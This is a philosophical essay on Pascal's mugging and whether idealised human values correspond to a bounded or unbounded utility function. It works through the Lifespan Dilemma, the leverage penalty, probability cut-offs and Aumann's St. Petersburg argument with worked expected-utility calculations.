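# Intuitions as evidence about the shape of idealised human values

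## Utility functions, intuitions and idealised values

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version from *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), a poorly dressed stranger in the street claims to have powers from outside the known universe. He offers to use them to save a googolplex of lives in exchange for five dollars. A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.

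Most people would keep the five dollars, and it is hard to think of a number of lives the stranger could name that would change their minds. But the chance that he is telling the truth is presumably not zero, and if that chance stayed fixed as he raised the number, an agent that simply multiplied lives by probability would eventually pay.

The refusal may reflect a ceiling in human values, so that past some point extra lives add too little to justify a real sacrifice when the odds are tiny. Or it may only reflect how people react to outlandish stories and to numbers nobody can picture, in which case they would change their minds if they could reason more clearly.

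In the original version of the case, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky had the stranger threaten to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, devised by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, each extra arrow repeats the previous operation. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 = 3^3 = 27. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. With three, 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), which is a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. (A tower of only five threes exceeds a googolplex.) The notation makes it easy to write a number too large for any ordinary small probability to offset. Yudkowsky's example of a small probability is a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction still gives, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

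### Lotteries and expected utility

Decision theorists call any set of possible outcomes, with a probability for each, a "lottery". Handing over the five dollars is a lottery in which almost certainly the money is gone and nothing else happens, but with some tiny probability a vast number of people live. Comparing lotteries requires a number for each outcome, and the standard way to get these numbers is by asking which other lotteries someone prefers.

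The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with three holidays. Suppose you like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Give Amsterdam the number 0 and Cardiff the number 1. Now consider a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until you would as soon have the lottery as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok gets 3/4. These numbers are utilities, and a utility function is the rule that assigns them. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum, over its outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

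EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

For the lottery above that gives 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, the same as Bangkok, as it should.

Utility in this sense describes which risks an agent would take for which outcomes, rather than pleasure or wellbeing. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, so the three holidays could be assigned 1, 4 and 5 just as well as 0, 3/4 and 1. Only the relative sizes of the gaps carry information. The choice of zero and unit doesn't affect whether utility has a ceiling, because shifting a bounded scale or stretching it by a fixed factor leaves it bounded.

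In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave a reason to rank lotteries by expected utility. They proved that an agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A (transitivity). If it ranks B between A and C, then it finds some mixture of A and C exactly as good as B (continuity). If it likes B at least as much as A, then it still does when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery (independence).

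The theorem guarantees that a consistent agent has a utility function, but it doesn't constrain the function's shape. An agent that cares only about paper clips, and about the billionth as much as the first, can satisfy all four conditions, and so can an agent that loses interest after the tenth clip. The textbook theorem covers a finite set of outcomes, which always has a best member, so whether utility has an upper limit only becomes a question when outcomes can keep improving without end. The theorem extends to that case as long as each lottery has finitely many possible results. Lotteries with infinitely many results need further axioms, some of which do restrict the function's shape.

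Actual people also break the conditions. The best-known demonstration comes from the economist Maurice Allais, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of it with a hundred numbered tickets. In one choice you can have $2,400 for sure, or else a lottery with a 66% chance of $2,400, a 33% chance of $2,500 and a 1% chance of nothing. In another you can have a 34% chance of $2,400 or a 33% chance of $2,500. Many people take the sure thing in the first case and the bigger prize in the second. No utility function allows that. Set the utility of $0 at zero. Taking the sure $2,400 implies

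u($2,400) > 0.66 u($2,400) + 0.33 u($2,500),

or 0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500). Preferring the 33% chance of $2,500 in the second choice implies exactly the reverse.

So strictly speaking, a typical person has no utility function, bounded or otherwise. *Unbounded linear utility functions?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that a function could at best approximate how someone behaves. The post also distinguishes this descriptive use of utility functions from a prescriptive one, in which the function is meant to guide choices. The question about the five dollars has to be about something more consistent than a person's present preferences.

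The usual candidate is a person's idealised values, meaning what that person would value with full information, consistent thinking and enough reflection. Some writers call these extrapolated values. They may differ from anything the person feels or wants now.

If consistent thinking includes the four conditions, idealised values have a utility function, and one can ask about its shape. But that assumption is disputable, since many people understand the algebra of the Allais choices and still see nothing irrational in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory captures all rational preferences: risk aversion, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and infinite or unbounded value. The question here concerns the last of these, so it relies on expected utility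 theory in a case where the theory is itself challenged.

### What "bounded" means in terms of choices

A utility function is bounded if no outcome scores above some ceiling or below some floor, and unbounded if at least one of those limits is missing. The numbers only represent an agent's preferences over lotteries, so it must be possible to restate boundedness in terms of what the agent would or would not do.

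Take some fixed cost. Let A be the way things are, and B the same but with five dollars gone. The agent's utility is unbounded above if, for every probability p greater than zero, there is some outcome C good enough that the agent would rather have B with a chance p of getting C instead than keep A. To see why this is the right translation, write out the comparison. The agent pays when

p·u(C) + (1 − p)·u(B) > u(A),

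which rearranges to

u(C) > u(B) + (u(A) − u(B))/p.

The right-hand side grows as p shrinks, but it is finite for any given p. If utility has no ceiling, some C has a utility above it. If utility has a ceiling M, no C does once p is at or below (u(A) − u(B))/(M − u(B)), and the agent refuses whatever C is offered. Likewise, an agent whose utility has no floor would, for any probability p, accept a fixed harm to escape a chance p of something sufficiently terrible.

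Several authors have arrived at this condition under different names. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) calls a theory reckless if it would give up any sure good, however great, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of some large enough finite one. It calls a theory timid if it would sometimes pass up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. The paper shows that a theory that maximises expected value is reckless exactly when value has no upper bound, and timid exactly when it has one. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises an older argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann. If your utility were unbounded, then for any chance, however slim, there would be some prize so good that you would trade a long and happy life for that chance of winning it. Aumann took this as a reason to think that utilities are bounded.

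A utility function can be unbounded without ever assigning an infinite value. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* (2025), another LessWrong essay, gives the example of the number of paper clips, which can be arbitrarily high but is always finite. Pascal's original wager offers an infinite prize, an eternal reward. The stranger offers only finite prizes, and the definition above doesn't require infinite ones.

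*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) brings out a subtler ambiguity. Russell calls the reckless condition fanaticism and states it in terms of happy lives: for any number n of them and any probability p above zero, there is a number N such that a probability p of N lives is better than n lives for certain. He points out that this combines an idea about how good outcomes are with an idea about how to weigh risks. Someone could hold that a world with twice as many happy people is always twice as good, and still think that goodness should not be weighted simply by its probability. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility does not separate the two ideas, because it is inferred from the agent's choices between gambles. A bounded utility function may therefore reflect a limit on how good things can get, or extreme caution about risking good things one could have for certain.

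### Three shapes

Let n be the number of good lives that ever exist, and suppose for simplicity that nothing else matters. Three utility functions are then enough for most of the argument.

The linear function u(n) = n expresses the linear utility hypothesis, the claim that n copies of a good thing are worth n times one copy, whatever else exists. With the logarithmic function u(n) = log₁₀(1 + n), each tenfold increase in lives adds about one unit. The function u(n) = n/(n + k), with k = 10^100, starts at 0, equals one half when n = k, and approaches 1 without reaching it.

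| Good lives (n) | Linear | Logarithmic (approx.) | n/(n + k), k = 10^100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^10 | 10^10 | 10 | about 10^−90 |
| 10^100 | 10^100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 10^102 | 10^102 | 102 | about 0.990 |
| 10^104 | 10^104 | 104 | about 0.9999 |
| googolplex | googolplex | 10^100 | just under 1 |

The middle column is included because utility can be unbounded even if each extra life, year or dollar matters less than the one before. People often infer a bound from diminishing returns, but the logarithm has steeply diminishing returns and still eventually exceeds any limit. As Beckstead and Thomas note, utility is bounded only if the returns diminish quickly enough. Refuting the linear utility hypothesis is therefore not enough to establish that utility is bounded.

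Suppose an agent is certain of 10^100 good lives and can swap them for a one-in-a-million chance of some larger number, with no lives otherwise. The linear agent swaps once the larger number passes 10^106. The logarithmic agent swaps only when log₁₀(1 + n) exceeds 100 million, which takes more than 10^100,000,000 lives. The agent with u(n) = n/(n + k) never swaps, because its utility is already 0.5 and the gamble's expected utility is at most one millionth. It is also timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense. With 10^104 lives guaranteed, it would not accept a drop in probability from 1 to 0.999 for any number of additional lives, because its utility is already about 0.9999 and the gamble's expected utility could not exceed 0.999.

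At ordinary scales, however, the bounded agent's utility is almost linear in the number of lives, because n/(n + k) is almost exactly n/k when n is tiny compared with k. Two million lives are worth twice as much to this agent as one million, to within roughly one part in 10^94. A bounded utility function is therefore compatible with caring about people in full proportion to their number in every real decision so far.

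Suppose the stranger approaches each of the three agents when ten billion good lives already exist and five dollars spent elsewhere would save a thousandth of a life. For a googolplex of lives, the linear agent pays unless the probability is below one in a thousand googolplexes. The logarithmic agent counts the five dollars as a loss of about 4 × 10^−14 and the googolplex as a gain of about 10^100, so it pays at any probability above roughly 4 × 10^−114. For the bounded agent, the loss is about 10^−103 and the gain is at most 1, so it pays only if the probability is above about 10^−103.

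Those last two cut-offs are surprisingly close, so a single offer would hardly distinguish the agents, but raising the offer does. At 3↑↑↑3 lives, the logarithmic agent's cut-off falls to practically zero, because 3↑↑↑3 is a power tower of more than seven trillion 3s and taking a logarithm removes only about one level. The bounded agent's cut-off stays at 10^−103 however large the offer gets.

But a bound does not by itself make an agent refuse. If this bounded agent thought the stranger had one chance in 10^50 of telling the truth, it would hand over the five dollars for a large enough number of lives. A bound guarantees that there is some probability below which no offer would persuade the agent. Whether the stranger's story falls below that probability depends on how high the bound is and how believable he is.

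### Intuitions, judgements and introspective reports

The evidence on the other side of the argument is what people think and feel when they hear the offer. These reactions are different kinds of evidence, so calling them all intuitions would be misleading.

Philosophers mostly use "intuition" to mean a state of mind in which something seems true to a person who hasn't inferred it from anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intuition gives two examples: that torturing a sentient being for fun is wrong, and that a square cannot have five sides. Another example, called the refusal intuition here, is that one should decline to make a real sacrifice for a tiny chance of a vast good, however vast. Having an intuition is not the same as believing it, and the intuition can remain after the person gives up the belief. For many people who study set theory, every condition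 still seems to pick out a set, namely the set of things that meet it, long after they have learned that this principle leads to a contradiction.

A considered judgement is what somebody concludes after thinking a case through, weighing the arguments and comparing it with other cases. Yudkowsky reached one in *Pascal's Mugging*: he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay the stranger because paying seemed "rational". He admitted that he could not explain this judgement, but wondered whether he had an instinct against being exploited by arguments that anyone could make, or was ignoring very small probabilities. Neither explanation requires a limit on how much he valued the lives.

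An introspective report is a claim about what one finds in one's own mind. In the same essay, Yudkowsky writes that it does not feel to him as if all those lives are really at stake, even at a very tiny probability. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* describes trying to picture an ideal utopia, adding more happy people or making one person happier still, and finding that the improvements seem to approach an optimum instead of piling up. Yudkowsky's feeling is about whether the stakes are real, which is closer to a matter of belief. The feeling described in *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* is about how much better things get, and it bears directly on the shape of a utility function.

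The refusal intuition concerns an act, so even if it is correct, a further argument is needed to reach a claim about utility. The utopia report is already a claim about levelling off, but it describes how improvements feel to someone imagining them one after another. A utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense describes which lotteries a person would take. A person could feel every new improvement as smaller than the last and still accept a gamble if the possible gain were large enough.

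## The argument from refused gambles to bounded utility

In 2017 Alex Mennen, a contributor to LessWrong, argued that people who refuse the stranger show that their utility is bounded. In much of the earlier discussion, people had treated the refusal as a puzzle, taking the linear utility hypothesis for granted and looking for a clever reason to keep the five dollars anyway. Mennen thought an agent with unbounded utility would just pay without looking for such a reason, and that our finding this so bizarre suggests we aren't such agents.

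To get from there to a claim about idealised values, the argument needs four premises:

1. People would refuse the stranger however much good he offered.
2. Their refusal does not come from the probabilities they assign, or from following some rule other than maximising expected utility.
3. The refusal expresses what they value and is not an error.
4. Their idealised values would keep it.

If all four premises are true, those idealised values are bounded. Mennen argues mainly for the first two. One reader objected that reporting an intuition cannot settle the matter, because people work out their ethics by reflective equilibrium, adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together. That objection applies to premises 3 and 4, which need a different kind of evidence and come up later.

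### Two cases against linear utility

Mennen's opening case is a choice between the certainty of humanity growing into a civilisation of 10^100 people living long and happy lives, and a gamble with a 10% chance of 10^102 such people and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. He expected almost everyone to take the sure thing and to think the gamble crazy. Under linear utility, the gamble is worth 0.1 × 10^102 = 10^101, ten times as much as the sure thing.

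Under logarithmic utility, however, the sure thing is worth 100 and the gamble only 0.1 × 102 = 10.2, so a logarithmic agent also refuses, although its utility has no ceiling. (At the same odds, it would gamble once the prize passed 10^1000 lives.) A bounded agent may refuse or accept, depending on its utility function. The function n/(n + k) with k = 10^100 gives 0.5 for the sure thing and about 0.099 for the gamble, so the agent refuses. With k = 10^200, the function is almost linear over this range, and the agent gambles as the linear agent does. Refusing here is therefore evidence against linearity between 10^100 and 10^102, but not evidence about whether utility has a limit.

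The case is still useful because it removes some of the usual excuses for turning the stranger away. Nobody in it could be lying, and 10% is not a tiny probability.

Some readers thought that it made things too easy by counting extinction as zero. Suppose extinction has a utility of −X, on top of which lives still count linearly. Then the sure thing wins if

0.1 × 10^102 − 0.9X < 10^100,

which holds when X is greater than 10^101. Mennen answered that a penalty of any fixed size stops mattering once the prize is large enough. With X = 10^102, for instance, a 10% chance of 10^110 lives would be easily worth the risk.

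One of these readers then went further and said that no finite number of lives would make a 90% chance of extinction acceptable. But this gives Mennen what he wants. Write E for extinction and S for the sure civilisation. To refuse for every N is to hold that

0.1u(N) + 0.9u(E) < u(S), or u(N) < 10u(S) − 9u(E), for every N.

The right-hand side is a fixed number, so it is a ceiling on the value of any population. The only way around this is to make extinction infinitely bad, or to rank avoiding it above everything else. Someone with either preference would give up any finite good to reduce the risk of extinction by any amount, and would have no utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, because those preferences violate continuity. We can also check whether extinction is what bothers people by replacing it with a future in which humanity carries on for a few more centuries and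 then dies out peacefully. To a linear agent this hardly differs from extinction today, since either is negligible next to 10^100 lives. If someone still refuses the gamble, a special horror of humanity ending now is not the reason.

Mennen's other case is about a single life. You can either live a normal life for n more years, or live the next year normally and then relive it n more times, with your memories of it erased before each repetition. Mennen expected nearly everyone to choose the normal life, even people who expected next year to be better than their average year. If the value of a life were the sum of the values of its years, those people would be making a mistake, because repeating an above-average year gives a higher total.

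People seem to care that the years build on one another, or at least differ. *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*, Mennen's follow-up essay, makes a similar point about other people's lives. Alice and Bob are both in danger and you can save only one of them. Then you learn that somebody has just made a copy of Alice, and that one of the two Alices is already safely on her way to a distant planet. Mennen sees this as a reason to save Bob, because one Alice will survive either way and Bob will die unless you save him.

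Both examples are evidence against simply adding up experiences, but neither gives a reason to expect an upper limit on value. A person could consider the hundredth repetition of a year worthless and still want new and different years without limit.

### What refusing at every stake would show

Refusing particular offers, however large, can't show that someone's utility is bounded. Suppose a person's utility rises by one unit each time the number of lives, written as a tower of exponents, gains a level. Their utility has no upper limit, but 3↑↑↑3 lives are worth only about 7.6 trillion units to them. Offered one chance in 10^50 of saving that many lives for five dollars, they would refuse as long as the money was worth more than 10^−37 of a unit to them, but they would pay for the same chance if the tower were tall enough.

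The first premise therefore has to describe a general attitude, the sense that no number would be large enough, rather than a list of refusals. Mennen says that basically everyone agrees they shouldn't pay at arbitrarily large stakes, but he doesn't cite a survey, and some of his readers suggested that perhaps people should pay. One would tentatively have taken the gamble on 10^102 lives, and suspected that other people were reluctant because they were comparing the exponents 100 and 102 instead of the populations.

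Suppose, though, that the attitude is as general as he says. Let p(N) be the probability that the stranger will deliver N lives, and v(N) the utility those lives would add. A person who multiplies probability by utility will refuse at every N if p(N) × v(N) always stays below the value of five dollars. This can happen because v(N) levels off, which is Mennen's explanation, or because p(N) falls as fast as v(N) rises. The person may also refuse without multiplying. The second premise has to exclude the last two possibilities, which is hard here because nobody knows what probability to assign to the stranger's offer.

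An argument by Robert Aumann avoids this difficulty by stating the odds. It belongs to the literature on the St. Petersburg paradox, which goes back to 1713. In the paradox, you flip a fair coin until it lands heads, and if that takes n flips, you win 2^n dollars. Each possible result adds one dollar to the expected value (1/2 × 2, then 1/4 × 4, then 1/8 × 8, and so on), so the expected value is infinite. But you have a three-in-four chance of winning four dollars or less.

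The mathematician Gabriel Cramér proposed a ceiling on the utility of money in 1728, arguing that a sensible person has no more use for twenty million coins than for ten million. He also noted that diminishing returns would resolve the paradox, and ten years later Daniel Bernoulli proposed that utility grows with the logarithm of wealth. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains, diminishing returns alone resolve only the version with those particular prizes, because larger prizes can make up for the lower value of each extra dollar.

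Aumann (1977), in *The St. Petersburg paradox*, pointed out that the prizes need not be money or commodities. The winner might enter a monastery, climb a mountain or do research with spectacular results. He therefore attributed the limit on utility to the person's preferences, not to a lack of good enough prizes, because he found it very unreasonable to trade a long and happy life for a slim chance at even the best of them.

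This test is cleaner than the one with the stranger, but it has two gaps. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* points out that the argument fails against someone for whom a long and happy life already has infinite utility, perhaps the greatest possible, because that person would not trade it for any prize. This position is consistent but strange to live by, since someone who held it could never accept a slightly higher chance of early death for a finite pleasure, as people do whenever they drive to a restaurant.

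The other gap is that Aumann's prizes go to the person choosing. I might want no more for myself than a long and happy life, and still care without limit about how many other people get one. If so, my utility function would be unbounded even though I share Aumann's intuition.

### The Lifespan Dilemma

Aumann's gambler is offered a single gamble that trades a good life for a remote chance of something better. In *The Lifespan Dilemma*, Yudkowsky breaks a gamble of this kind into small steps, each of which looks favourable. He built on Wei Dai's objection to unbounded utility, which used the single gamble. Dai argued that an agent that places unbounded value on lifespan would swap an 80% chance of a very long life for one chance in 3↑↑↑3 of a sufficiently longer one.

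You begin with an 80% chance of living 10^(10^10) years and a 20% chance of dying within the hour. Omega, a being that always keeps its word, offers, for one penny, to raise your possible lifespan to 10^(10^(10^10)) years while multiplying your chance of survival by 0.999999, which lowers it to 79.99992%. You accept. Omega then offers to do the same again for free, and then again.

After n steps your chance of survival is 0.8 × 0.999999^n, so it takes about a million times ln(0.8/p) steps to fall to p. If you survive, your lifespan is a power tower of tens that gains one level with each step.

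| Steps taken | Chance of surviving the hour | Tens in the tower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 3 |
| 1 | 79.99992% | 4 |
| about 693,000 | 40% | about 693,000 |
| about 4.4 million | 1% | about 4.4 million |
| about 9 million | 1 in 10,000 | about 9 million |
| about 2.3 billion | 1 in 10^1000 | about 2.3 billion |

By the last row you are practically certain to die within the hour. Omega now offers to restore your original 80% chance for another penny. If you agree, you will have paid two cents to end up where you started.

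Someone who accepts every step but prefers the starting point to the end has circular preferences, which violate transitivity. To avoid this, they must give up at least one of these reactions. In *Lifespan Dilemma*, steven0461 and Yudkowsky conclude that anyone who rejects the near-certain death seems to need either a bounded utility function or some rule other than expected utility.

If utility is bounded, you will stop accepting these trades before your chance of survival falls below a level that can be calculated. Suppose dying within the hour has a utility of zero, and the lifespan you start with is worth half of the most that any lifespan could be worth. Your initial gamble, with its 80% chance of survival, then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the maximum. A gamble with a survival chance below 40% can't match that, whatever the lifespan, so you will refuse to trade before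 your chance falls that low. An agent with logarithmic utility has no such limit. The first trade raises the logarithm of its lifespan from 10^10 to 10^(10^10) and reduces its chance of survival by only a millionth of its current value, and later trades are even more favourable.

But refusing a step doesn't prove that one's utility is bounded. The person described above, who gains one unit of utility per level of the tower, would stop after about a million steps. By then each new level adds less than a millionth to the value of surviving, and the chance of survival is down to about 29%. In Yudkowsky's offer for this person, Omega starts again from an 80% chance of a lifespan given by a tower ten tens high, and proposes to replace that tower with one that has as many levels as the first tower's value, while multiplying the chance of survival by 0.9999999999. Anyone with unbounded utility will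 accept some sequence of offers that leads to almost certain death, if the lifespans grow fast enough.

The dilemma is mixed evidence for a bound. The reaction to the end of the path supports one, but the reaction to each step counts against it, since turning down such an enormous gain for so small a risk seems absurd too. Yudkowsky wrote that the dilemma confused him, and that his intuitive responses became stranger the more he demanded answers of himself. The dilemma does have a clear advantage over the stranger in the street, because Omega is honest and the probabilities are given, so doubts about the offer can't explain a refusal.

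### The leverage penalty

Doubts about the offer are the obvious explanation for a refusal in the street. But they can explain a refusal at every stake only if they grow quickly as the offer grows. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a principled reason why they might, which Yudkowsky developed in *Pascal's Muggle* as the "leverage penalty".

Suppose one of n people has a unique opportunity to affect all the others. A person picked at random from the n has only a one in n chance of being that person, so a story that puts you in that position is less credible by a factor of n. When the stranger raises his offer from a billion lives to a billion billion, this penalty makes him a billion times less credible, and the expected number of lives saved stays the same. If that expected number is a billionth of a life, he can't increase it by naming a larger number, so even a linear agent keeps the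 five dollars.

Mennen replies that people don't believe anything like this. Someone who gives the stranger one chance in 3↑↑↑3 of telling the truth is so certain he is lying that no evidence could change their mind. Yudkowsky had already seen this problem. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the stranger snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears in the sky, but a person who applies the penalty must still believe the offer is bogus. Yudkowsky estimates that the chance of such evidence being fake can't be much lower than 1 in 10^(10^26), which is far too large for the evidence to overcome a prior of 1 in 3↑↑↑3.

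Real people would waver about whether the stranger is lying, which Mennen illustrates with a side bet. Suppose the stranger, after his display, adds that if he is telling the truth about the lives, then some unlikely claim X is also true. Later a third party offers you a bet on X. You would probably take it at good enough odds, because the display gave you some reason to believe the stranger about X. But if you were as sure he was lying as the penalty requires, you would ignore his remark.

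Yudkowsky answered that a person might apply the penalty now and drop it on seeing the evidence, since nobody has the computing power to work out every implication in advance. But imagining the sky opening takes little computing power. Suppose you think you would then give the stranger's claim a probability of one in a thousand, and that the chance of ever seeing such a thing is about 10^−12. Then your probability for the claim today must be at least 10^−3 × 10^−12 = 10^−15. With linear utility and 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake, that is far more than enough to justify paying.

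I think Mennen is right about what people believe, at least when they think the hypothetical through. But he goes too far with Yudkowsky, who had admitted to feeling a bit nervous about handing over five dollars at a probability of around 10^9/3↑↑↑3. Mennen takes this as an admission that Yudkowsky's utility is bounded, but a person can be nervous about a conclusion and still accept it.

*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* still defends the penalty. It argues that, given the results of Beckstead and Thomas, the most promising way to justify not paying the stranger is to be extremely confident that he is lying or mistaken. It concedes that penalising large stakes doesn't eliminate every long shot, and that new evidence might overcome the penalty.

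Mennen also tried to show that an ideal agent shouldn't use the penalty at all. He thought such an agent should follow updateless decision theory, which means choosing the policy that does best by the probabilities it held before learning its own situation. In one possible world, 3↑↑↑3 copies of you live in a simulated universe. A "Matrix Lord" with power over that universe approaches one copy in disguise and kills the rest if that copy doesn't pay. All the copies follow the same policy, so it doesn't matter which one he approaches, and the one-in-n argument doesn't apply. This world is very unlikely, but its probability is greater than one in 3↑↑↑3, so a linear agent should adopt a policy of paying.

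His readers found the flaw, and he conceded it. A much more likely world has just as many copies, no Matrix Lords, and the usual number of frauds. If one copy in ten billion meets a fraud, the policy of paying costs five dollars 3↑↑↑3 × 10^−10 times. The number 3↑↑↑3 now appears on both sides and cancels. You then keep your money, because the odds of meeting an honest Matrix Lord are too low to justify the cost of paying ordinary frauds.

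Mennen then imagines a world with (3↑↑↑3)^2 copies, in which 3↑↑↑3 of them meet honest Matrix Lords who each control the fate of 3↑↑↑3 others. Taking that world into account, you should pay. A world of the same size that contains only frauds reverses the answer, a still larger world with honest Lords reverses it again, and so on forever. Mennen compares this to asking whether 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … adds to 0 or 1. The sum doesn't converge, so linear utility recommends neither paying nor refusing.

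This is a more serious objection to linear utility than the one Mennen started with, but it also weakens the evidence from our refusal to pay the stranger. He had claimed that agents with unbounded utility would pay. If a linear agent has no determinate answer once it considers every possible world, then refusing doesn't distinguish us from it. Mennen concedes this in *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*, where he calls it a mistake to have reached his earlier verdict by considering only a few salient possibilities. Aumann's gamble and the individual steps of the Lifespan Dilemma avoid the problem because each has two outcomes with stated probabilities, so the expected utility converges.

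Mennen allows one case in which linear utility avoids the problem, where experiences have different weights and the weights of everything in the universe add up to a finite total. Value could then be proportional to weight and still be bounded. If you thought your own weight was 10^−100 of the total, the stranger could offer you at most something 10^100 times as weighty as yourself, whatever number he named. Mennen doubts that such a physical quantity exists, and sees no reason to care more about experiences in one region than another if it doesn't.

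### Ignoring small probabilities

Maybe people treat a small enough chance as zero instead of multiplying by it. In 1777 the naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, argued that this was reasonable. A healthy man of 56 doesn't worry about dying in the next twenty-four hours, although the odds against it in the mortality tables were only 10,189 to 1. Buffon concluded that one may disregard any probability of 1 in 10,000 or less.

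As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, ignoring such risks isn't rational just because people do it. It is also hard to say which outcomes to ignore, since any particular order of a shuffled deck of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67, but one of them is going to come up. The philosopher Nicholas Smith has defended a more flexible version, in which every lottery has some probability threshold below which a rational person may ignore outcomes, but the threshold can differ between lotteries.

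It has to be an actual threshold, because giving small probabilities less weight isn't enough. The philosopher Lara Buchak discusses a rule that replaces a probability p with p², so that a one-in-a-million chance counts as one in a trillion. An agent with unbounded utility that follows this rule needs a much bigger prize to accept a long-shot gamble, but some prize is still big enough. Buchak acknowledges that the St. Petersburg paradox returns when the prizes are raised to compensate, so she also needs a cut-off.

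A person with a cut-off can refuse the stranger at every stake and still have unbounded utility above the cut-off. (Strictly speaking, this person has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, because a cut-off breaks the required conditions, so the refusal wouldn't be evidence about the shape of one.) A cut-off is therefore a rival to Mennen's explanation, and refusing the stranger is consistent with both.

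In the Lifespan Dilemma, a logarithmic agent with Buffon's cut-off ignores chances below 1 in 10,000. Each of Omega's offers still looks good to the agent while its chance of survival stays above that level, so it accepts about nine million of them and stops only when its chance is just above the cut-off. The agent avoids ending up with a 1-in-10^1000 chance of survival, but it has still traded an 80% chance of an unimaginably long life for a chance of about 1 in 10,000.

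I expect most people who dislike the end of the path would also dislike this, and a 1% chance too. A bound explains all these refusals. A cut-off would explain them only if people ignored probabilities of 1%, and hardly anybody thinks a 1% chance of dying this afternoon is negligible. Ignoring small probabilities may well be part of why people turn the stranger away, but it doesn't explain why they would also turn down the better odds.

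### Refusing to reward the stranger

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes on rationality and decision-making, answered both Yudkowsky and Mennen by looking at what happens to people who pay. He agreed that he wouldn't hand over the five dollars at first, and that he thought the chance the stranger was honest was far higher than five in a googolplex. Those two positions look contradictory if he multiplies the probability by the stakes. If the sky then opened, he would pay, even though he would still think it more likely that he was dreaming or had gone mad.

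On Mowshowitz's account, the change is in who can profit from a policy of paying. Anyone can name a large number, so if you pay people who name large numbers, more people will come and name them. Ordinary muggers carry guns rather than bananas because people hand over their wallets when threatened with guns. If people gave in to bananas, muggers would carry those. Someone who can tear open the sky has no need to cheat you out of five dollars, and paying him doesn't encourage anyone who can't do the same. Mowshowitz deliberately considers the case in which his utility is unbounded, or has an absurdly high bound, and he thinks he can still refuse the original offer.

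He describes a real part of the refusal, since many people first suspect that the stranger is trying to take advantage of them. Yudkowsky, who said in *Pascal's Mugging* that he had no satisfactory resolution, had wondered about such an instinct. This suspicion also explains why people would change their minds when the sky opens. But a bound on utility can explain the change too, since one chance in a thousand is far above a cut-off like 10^−103.

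Mennen objects that the cost of attracting frauds is far too small to justify refusing to pay. Hardly anyone would bother to find a person who pays Pascal's muggers, and each fraud would gain only five dollars. If you cared about 3↑↑↑3 lives 3↑↑↑3 times as much as about one, you would pay everyone who asked, in case one of them was honest. When you ran out of money, you would look desperately for more.

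Mowshowitz responded to this kind of objection by arguing that his policy has effects beyond his own street. People in other simulated worlds, and the Matrix Lords themselves, may reason as he does, so a policy of giving in to large numbers would do harm on the same vast scale as the good on offer. That harm would offset the good, but the argument brings back the problem of worlds within worlds, where the answer depends on which possibility one considers last.

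The fear of being exploited also doesn't apply to Aumann's gamble, where nobody gains if you give up your long and happy life. If you refuse that gamble too, however good the prize, the fear can't be a reason for your choice, though it might still be a cause. People are used to turning down offers that are too good to be true, and may do so out of habit even when told that this one is genuine.

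## Intuitions against bounded utility, and the impossibility proofs

A ceiling on utility would explain why people turn the stranger away and refuse Aumann's gamble. But it would also commit an agent to other choices, some of which look as strange as handing over the five dollars.

### Close to the ceiling

The timid agent from before, with u(n) = n/(n + k) and k = 10^100, becomes more cautious the more it has. With n lives for certain, it refuses any extra risk above k/(n + k) of losing everything, whatever it stands to gain. At 10^105 lives that limit is about 1 in 100,000, so the agent declines an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 even for 3↑↑↑3 lives.

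Some people would decline too, since 10^105 lives are a lot to lose. Beckstead and Thomas describe a case with much less at risk. A raffle has a 10% chance of setting off a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer could redesign the mechanism to save 10,000, but the new version has a 1% chance of failing and saving only 999. Each further redesign multiplies the number saved by ten if the mechanism works and reduces it by one if the mechanism fails. Every redesign looks like an obvious improvement. The bounded agent accepts about two hundred of them and then stops. Once the working mechanism would save 10^202 people, the agent won't accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving one fewer life for any further increase.

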